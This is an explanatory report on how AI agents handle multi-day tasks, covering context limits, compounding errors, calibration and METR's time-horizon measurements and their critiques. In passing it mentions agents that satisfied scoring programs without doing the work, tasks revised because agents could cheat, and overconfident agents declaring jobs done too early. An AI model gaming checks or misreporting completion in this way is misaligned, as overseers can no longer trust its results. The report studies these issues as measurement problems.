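# AI agents on multi-day tasks: the evidence on context limits, learning from experience and calibrated confidence

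## What a multi-day task asks of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, sees the result and decides what to do next. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and researchers use them to run experiments and analyse data.

By late 2026, agents complete many tasks that would take a skilled person days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents inside the company that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now estimates that the best models can complete tasks that take a human about a work week. Agents still fail at plenty of other multi-day work, and engineers and researchers have proposed three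 main obstacles: an agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, it keeps little of what it learns on the job, and it misjudges how likely it is to succeed.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It handles text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so the software around it, called the harness, supplies tools for this. The harness also selects the text the model sees and stores the model's notes. According to *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026), it also determines when the model runs and what the model may do.

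*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes each step of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a short description of the computer the agent works on, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which can either request a tool call or write a message to the user. If the model requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. If the model writes a message to the user, the loop ends and control returns to them. The message may be a report of finished work or a question.

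The model keeps no information between calls, so every call has to include the whole record so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call contains 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together contain about five million. Providers reduce the computation by caching, which reuses earlier results for the beginning of the prompt as long as it stays exactly the same. Codex is therefore designed to add new text at the end and leave the older text unchanged.

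The record cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. The prompt and the model's own output must both fit in it. Modern windows reach a million tokens or more (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PRO-LONG*). That is several long novels' worth, but the window has to hold every message, every file the agent has opened and every line a command has printed, and one carelessly written command can print tens of thousands of lines. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani doubts that a 24-hour run will fit into any window developers currently plan.

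As the record nears the limit, the harness usually turns to compaction, replacing the older part of the record with a summary so that work can continue within the window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how the company's coding agent, Claude Code, does this. The harness gives the model its own record and asks for a summary. The model keeps design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A gentler method clears only old tool results, on the assumption that an agent rarely needs the raw output of a command from hours ago. During compaction, the model may discard a small detail that only later proves important.

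Agents therefore also keep notes in files outside the window and read them back after a reset (a fresh start with an empty window). Some harnesses load a file of standing instructions at the start of every session. A University of Virginia course page on Claude Code recommends keeping that file under 200 lines, since it also takes up window space. Fox and colleagues distinguish the text in an agent's window from the text it could reach with a tool. A log on disk can hold ten million tokens or more, and a coding agent can search it with a short program. But the agent will find what it needs only if it runs a search, and searches for roughly the right thing.

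None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. If an agent does better in the afternoon than in the morning, it is because its context window now contains something useful. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the improvement disappears when the text leaves the window, unless a summary or a note brings it back. Continual learning is the broader term for lasting improvement from a sequence of experiences, whether the agent stores what it learned in notes, in context or in weights. Osmani quotes Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

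An agent's performance therefore depends on the model and the harness, and both change quickly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. A failure from early 2026 may have come from a weakness that newer models no longer have, or from a workaround they no longer need.

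### An example: moving a company's database

Suppose a company wants to move its customer and invoice records from an old database to a new one. (The case and all its figures are invented.) It gives the job to an agent on Wednesday morning and wants to switch over on Friday evening, when few customers are buying. An engineer checks in once a day.

On Wednesday the agent lists the old database's 140 tables, writes a script to copy them and tries it on the customer table. It notices that several hundred customers have the same date of birth, 1 January 1900. After an hour of investigation, it finds that the old database does not accept an empty date, so for years the staff entered 1 January 1900 whenever they did not know the real one. The agent changes the script to leave those dates blank and moves on to the next table.

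By Thursday noon the record has nearly filled the context window, so the harness compacts it. The new summary lists the finished tables, the remaining ones, the script's location and two unresolved errors. It leaves out the issue with the birthdays, which seems settled by then. A human colleague writing a half-page handover might well leave it out too.

Limited context is an obstacle because three days of work produce more text than the context window holds. The agent therefore always acts on a selection from what it has seen, and a poor selection on Thursday can cause an error on Friday. A bigger window would delay compaction, but it might not be enough, because Anthropic also describes recall gradually becoming less accurate as the window fills.

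On Friday the agent reaches the invoices table, where unpaid invoices again have a payment date of 1 January 1900. The new database counts any invoice with a payment date as paid. If the script copies the dates unchanged, the database will show several thousand customers as owing the company nothing. The simplest checks will not catch this, since the row counts match and every copied value is identical to the original.

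The agent would catch this if it had written down Wednesday's lesson in a general enough form. A note about blank birthdays in the customer table would not help much, because the agent needs to know that 1 January 1900 means "unknown" everywhere in the old database, and on Wednesday it had looked closely at only one table. Anthropic makes the same point about its work on agent memory, that to learn from experience a model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

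So the obstacle here is learning on the job. An engineer who had lost an hour to those birthdays would probably distrust every date in the system by Friday, with or without a note. The agent's weights don't change between Wednesday and Friday, so it retains only what is in the summary and the notes. People disagree about the remedy. Nijkamp and colleagues argue that an agent must first be able to keep running without forgetting, which the harness should handle, and that any method that updates weights should have to retain more than an agent that only takes notes.

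Suppose the note was good and the agent repairs the invoices in time. At six on Friday evening, every check passes except one: the total that customers owe differs slightly between the two databases. The cause could be rounding, or another old staff habit that nobody has mentioned. The agent can switch over now or end its turn with a question to the engineer, who will not see it until the next morning.

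Whether the agent should go ahead or ask the engineer first depends on how likely the switch is to fail. Suppose that a failed switch would take 40 hours to repair, that a night's delay is as bad as four hours of repair work, and that the engineer would find any fault. Then going ahead makes sense only if the chance of failure is below one in ten. An agent that estimates the chance at one in twenty will go ahead. If one in five such switches actually fails, it should have asked, but it might not have known this even with a perfect memory of the previous two days.

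The remaining obstacle is poor calibration. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. An overconfident agent may keep going when it should stop, or declare the job finished too early, while an underconfident one may stop over minor problems and leave the work idle overnight. A person is usually there to notice on a ten-minute task, but over three days the agent faces many such decisions alone.

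Some problems in a multi-day task fall outside these three headings. The computer may restart on Thursday night, or a network connection may drop halfway through a large table. Nijkamp and colleagues list four limits that a long task exceeds: the context window, the lifetime of the running program, the interval between a person's visits, and the time before some component breaks. A good harness can handle a restart without the model's help, for example by saving progress to a file and resuming from there. It is harder to see how a harness alone could supply the note the agent needs on Wednesday or accurate odds on Friday.

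### Four meanings of "long"

Reports on agents use "long" for at least four different quantities: the time a person would need, the agent's running time, the number of actions it takes and the amount of simulated time. The database job might take a contractor two weeks, and an agent three days and 3,000 actions, with no simulated time. Calling it a "three-day task" describes only the running time.

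Often the figure is the time a person would need. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a job that takes an expert eight hours may take an agent only an hour or two. The time also depends on the person. METR's estimates describe someone skilled but new to the project, and an engineer who had looked after the old database for ten years would know about 1 January 1900 and finish sooner.

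Running time is the clock time that passes while an agent is at work. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure counts the hours agents ran, not what they achieved. It therefore doesn't show that output tripled. An agent may also do very little during a long run. If a large table takes eight hours to copy, the agent issues one command and waits.

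Other reports count actions or tokens. A single game of NetHack, an old dungeon-exploration computer game, can take more than 10,000 actions, according to Fox and colleagues. Most of those are single key presses for a human player, who can make 10,000 of them within hours. A high count also does not necessarily mean that the parts of a task depend on one another. METR's example is a search for a few items hidden in ten million words, which uses a huge number of tokens but could be split among many readers working in parallel. METR likewise regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Friday's invoices were difficult because of something that happened on Wednesday, and a count of actions does not measure that kind of dependence.

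The last meaning is the time that passes inside a simulation. In a simulated shop, for example, an agent might set prices and order stock, taking about four actions per simulated day. A year would then take about 1,500 actions, which the agent might finish in an afternoon. That is half as many actions as the three-day database job takes.

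## How small error rates add up over a long task

A long task can be likely to fail even when each step is very likely to succeed. Suppose every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. An agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, its chance of finishing is 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand.

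If an agent completes each step with accuracy p, the number of steps it can complete at a chosen success rate s is n = ln(s)/ln(p), which comes from solving pⁿ = s. For a 50% success rate, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress. A rise from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks about ten times longer.

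The database migration described earlier took 3,000 actions. An agent with 99.9% accuracy per action would finish it without a mistake about 5% of the time. To have even odds of doing so, it would need to average no more than one mistake in roughly 4,300 actions.

### The half-life model

Steps are an awkward unit, since one step may be a key press and another a day-long computation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by human working time instead. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate produces the same curve as radioactive decay:

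P = 0.5^(t/T50)

Here t is the time the task takes a human and T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate s, because t/T50 = ln(s)/ln(0.5). This ratio is 0.32 for 80% and 0.0145, or 1/69, for 99%. By this formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly METR's current estimate for the best models, would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of up to 13 hours, and 99% reliability only on tasks of up to 35 minutes.

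Ord compared the constant-hazard model with METR's data from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. The constant-hazard model fit human results less well. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put their success rate near 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord also pointed out that pooling results from people of different ability would make the success rate fall more slowly in the same way.

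### When agents repair their errors

Both formulas treat every error as final, but agents fix many of theirs. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that browsed the web and edited documents. The agents repaired 725 of these errors without help, typically within two or three steps. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%.

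If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and repairs a share r of its errors, lasting errors occur at a rate of e(1 − r) per step. Repairing half of its errors doubles the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate, and repairing nine in ten multiplies it by ten. The success rate still falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly. To escape this compounding, an agent has to find nearly all of its errors while there is still time to fix them, for instance through a good test.

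Repairing only some errors seems to help little. In runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 20.6% when they repaired none and 18.0% when they repaired only some. Part of that gap may be because errors are easier to repair on easier tasks. Most of the repaired errors also showed their effects almost at once, whereas in the migration a rule the agent learned on Wednesday only mattered again on Friday. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to fix through self-correction.

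### When errors lead to more errors

An agent can also do worse than the independence assumption predicts. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

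Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having kept every total correct. With a steady 99% accuracy on each turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall below 50%. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

One possible cause was the growing length of the record, since models tend to lose accuracy on longer inputs. Another was the model's own mistakes, which the record by then included. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect when the history was all correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and found that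 making models larger did not eliminate it. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar effect within single long answers, where earlier errors lowered later accuracy independently of length.

By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations: reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees, and the models worked out each turn afresh without referring back to their earlier answers. Training on the model's own mistakes may matter here. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models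 to correct artificial errors and found that the models often repeated their own mistakes even after noticing them.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the simple formula held, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900. These are all 2025 models, and adding numbers from a list is much simpler than the work agents do.

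Small models still show the problem in tool use. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), all six small models tested became more likely to repeat a failed command once it and its error message were in their record. They repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

Evidence suggests that newer and larger models can benefit from seeing their own errors. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) froze agents at 319 points where they had just saved a wrong value, edited their history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 carry on. With a truthful note about the mistake that included the correct value, the models got 66% of upcoming items right, compared with 51% with a neutral note. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value,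 but left the wrong one in place. The models then got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history.

In the running-sum task, removing the history helped models without reasoning, but a wrong answer in that task changed nothing outside the conversation. An agent's wrong entry stays in the database, and a summary that leaves it out also removes the agent's reason to go back and fix it. In every version of the experiment, the wrong value stayed in place, and the rewritten record also showed the step as finished. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether seeing past errors, by itself, still makes these newer models err more.

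### Do measured success rates fit a constant hazard?

Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* replaces it with a Weibull curve, P = 0.5^((t/T50)^k), a standard tool in survival analysis with one extra parameter, k. With k = 1 this is the half-life model, and with k below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on. Fits to METR's data gave a k below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

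| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 99% success | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Longest task at 80% success | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 160-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The agent does better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about 20 times longer. He therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

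Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce a falling hazard curve even if an agent's chance of failing stays constant as it works through each task. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It completes about 75% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would complete about 5% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes 47% of them, nearly all from the easier half. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of the kind Ord relied on are compatible with a falling, constant or even rising hazard within each task.

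Repeated attempts at the same task can help because they show how much tasks differ. Using such attempts, Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that hazards fall within a task. The estimates pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, but results from the newer release were less consistent. All of these estimates assume that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task made up of the same steps.

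Zhao then tested that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, where the 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt contributed most. Both models are small and neither was working as an agent, but the same step can evidently have a different error rate in a longer task, which a formula with a single fixed p can't account for.

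### The cost of a success

The half-life model also leads to a pessimistic argument about cost. If an agent costs c per hour of human-equivalent work, one attempt at a task of length t costs c × t. The agent needs an average of 1/P = 2^(t/T50) attempts to succeed, so each success costs c × t × 2^(t/T50). A person paid w per hour costs w × t, which grows only in proportion to length. The agent is therefore cheaper only for tasks shorter than T50 × log₂(w/c).

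If the agent costs a tenth as much per hour as a person, that limit is 3.3 times the agent's horizon, or 133 hours for a 40-hour horizon. Cutting the agent's price by another factor of ten raises the limit to 266 hours, and so does doubling its horizon. On this view, cheaper computing does little for very long tasks unless reliability also improves.

The hourly price of using an agent may rise as tasks get longer. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart to estimate that GPT-5 cost about $13 per human-equivalent hour on 45-minute tasks and $120, roughly a human engineer's hourly rate, on two-hour tasks. Ord cautioned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

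The exponential part of the argument is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on a constant hazard rate. On a task ten times the agent's horizon, the half-life model implies 1,024 attempts per success, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 implies about 16. The argument also assumes that repeated attempts are independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that grouped attempts by model and task. In 83% of the groups, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. This suggests that a model often either succeeds at a task on the first attempt or keeps failing however many times it retries.

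An agent rarely has to start again from the beginning. If a task has 3,000 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, a flawless run without checks would take about 12 trillion attempts. But if a reliable test follows every ten steps and the agent repeats only the stretch that failed, each stretch succeeds about 90% of the time. The whole task then takes about 3,300 steps, and that total grows in proportion to the task's length. *LEAD* (2026) supports this approach for puzzles and algorithms, where isolating individual steps improved reliability more than shortening the record did. The way an agent retries may also matter. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models did better when they wrote a new program than when they tried to repair a failed one.

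The saving depends on what the checks catch and how much they cost. In the migration, a row count after every table would have missed the invoices wrongly marked as paid. An engineer who knew the old database might have caught them, but would have had to inspect the work after each stretch, and cheaper computing does not reduce the cost of the engineer's time.

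## Tests that time tasks by how long people take

The curves in the previous section all start from the length of task that an agent completes half the time. METR publishes the best-known estimates of this length, and many people now judge the pace of AI progress by METR's graph. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write that the *New York Times* has compared the graph to Moore's law, and that the graph has encouraged calls to slow AI development, including from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

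### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A program scores the results. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If those attempts took two hours and eight hours, for example, it would count as a four-hour task. Where too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

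The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR first tries a new model on a small practice set to choose a harness. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs where the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and correct those scores by hand.

METR next fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

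Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time and P/(1 − P) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, t = 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are four to one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Between 15 minutes and an hour, task length doubles twice and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling halves the odds. The curve therefore predicts success on about two thirds of half-hour tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. If the same slope held for an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50%, it would succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks, which is between the 13 hours and 6 hours from Ord's two curves.

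The 50% is an average over many tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and METR examined its results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent may therefore be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail at a particular two-hour job, without the user knowing which.

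### From the 2025 paper to the suites of 2026

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They chose task length because, according to METR's summary of the same title (2025), agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any single step. In the paper's data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

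In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different testing software (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or an agent could cheat. It then remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
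|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's new tasks and software changed the estimated horizons of models that had not themselves changed. At the start of January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's authors, gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. By the end of the month, the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the estimated pace of progress also rose, with the doubling time for models released since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The new software had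 less effect, though it reduced GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks from 9 minutes to 6.

The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

Within weeks, the new suite was almost too easy to measure new models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of sufficiently hard tasks. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to estimate it precisely. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the length of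 the longest task, and a few results can move the estimate by many hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but considers the 14 solved tasks strong evidence of progress.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

### The update of November 2026

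METR needed longer tasks and added them in its next update, on 20 November. In the accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

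Faisal, citing the technology publication *The Information*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that now have a horizon of about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Progress therefore seems to have continued at about its recent pace, nearly twice as fast as the seven-month doubling in the original paper.

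Forecasts from earlier in the year suggest this was hard to predict. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After seeing the results for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours but doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it. A work week is near the top of the January range and well below the later forecast, though the November tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind.

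METR measures the horizon mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check. AI companies train models heavily on such tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this has produced large gains in coding and mathematics. This training is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. AI research involves many such choices, and METR wants to know whether AI could automate it, so it also tested models on judgment.

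One of these tests asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing a good evaluation means choosing something worth measuring and foreseeing how the result could mislead, and a program can't easily check either. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

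Those statements are compatible only if a design can meet the bar and still be somewhat worse than one METR would want to use. Faisal goes further, saying that no model meets the bar on judgment-heavy work, which is hard to reconcile with METR's quoted wording. The evidence better supports the conclusion that the designs have improved from plainly inadequate to borderline, but that METR's researchers still did not find them useful.

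Another test had models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. It may draw on the same material as Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a set of conceptual arguments with ratings of their quality, which METR (2026) used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before release. The evaluation also included a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent in that contest can time each attempt and try again, but it gets no such feedback on whether an argument is good.

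Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR report, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. METR can plot a trend from years of results on tasks with checkable answers, but its evidence on judgment consists of a few tests scored by people and a comparison with the previous year.

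### Criticisms of the estimates

Early critics focused on how few tasks supported the numbers. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the 2025 results for tasks of two to four hours rested on only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. It suggests this may be why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero in that range, and argues that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR has since doubled its number of long tasks, but Opus 4.6's interval shows that there were soon too few to measure better models precisely.

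Another weakness is that METR's fit treats each human time as exact, although it may come from two or three successful attempts or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that makes all tasks look too long or too short shifts every model's horizon by the same proportion and does not change the growth rate.

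The horizons themselves moved much more. If METR's timings were consistently off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's average leaves out failed human attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR expects an error in the other direction, since its contractors are new to each task and so probably slow.

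ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they would for an average engineer. This would make the newest models' horizons too low compared with older models', and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons are growing. Guessing too high for how long the longest tasks take would have the opposite effect.

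Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at Berkeley, questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks without it, replacing the straight line it implies with a flexible curve, the same for every AI, whose shape was fitted to the data. They also fitted a fuller statistical model in which tasks of the same human length can differ in difficulty, related tasks tend to be hard or easy together, and repeated runs of one AI on one task tend to have the same outcome. To compare the methods, they fitted each to four fifths of the data and tested its predictions on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing.

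Their curves predicted success better overall than METR's approach. On these curves, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the apparent progress from GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, to the models of early 2025 was within this range. Each doubling of the horizon since then represents a larger gain in ability than one within that range.

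They do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons, and they found that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite. But their data end in May 2026, before METR added its longest tasks, and for 29% of the tasks they used expert values instead of measured human times. Their analysis cannot show whether difficulty keeps rising steadily from tasks that take a day to tasks that take a week.

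A broader objection is that no benchmark has units of equal size. According to *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, so it can't show whether progress is speeding up. Human time avoids part of this problem, since an hour is the same length anywhere on the scale. But equal ratios of time don't necessarily reflect equal gains in ability, and in the flat stretch they don't. "The horizon doubled in four months" can still be a correct statement about tasks, but the graph doesn't support the claim that AI became twice as capable.

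### Why a week-long horizon does not cover any week of a job

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR advises against reading a horizon that way, partly because the people it times are newcomers who lack an employee's knowledge of the project. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

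The remaining reason is that METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and a score that a program can calculate, and they seldom require dealing with other people. In the 2025 paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents succeeded much less often when it judged their output as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

OpenAI has also reported that its models do less well on tasks that employees give them than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the graph greatly overstates what AI can do at work. Naam put the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on the companies' own work. When Naam compared estimates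 for the same models, the ratios were 33 and 41. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score; METR did not measure it. If success rates fell with task length as steeply as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's November figure of about 40 hours at 50% success would give about ten hours at 80%, still about 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

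Some of the tasks that employees set may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which raises the required odds of success from 4:1 to 16:1. With the same slope, that would cut its 80% horizon to a quarter of its length. METR's suite probably has few impossible tasks, since people have completed most of the tasks in it. This adjustment would explain part of the gap, but a factor of more than ten would remain, and the messiness of ordinary work is a plausible cause of much of that.

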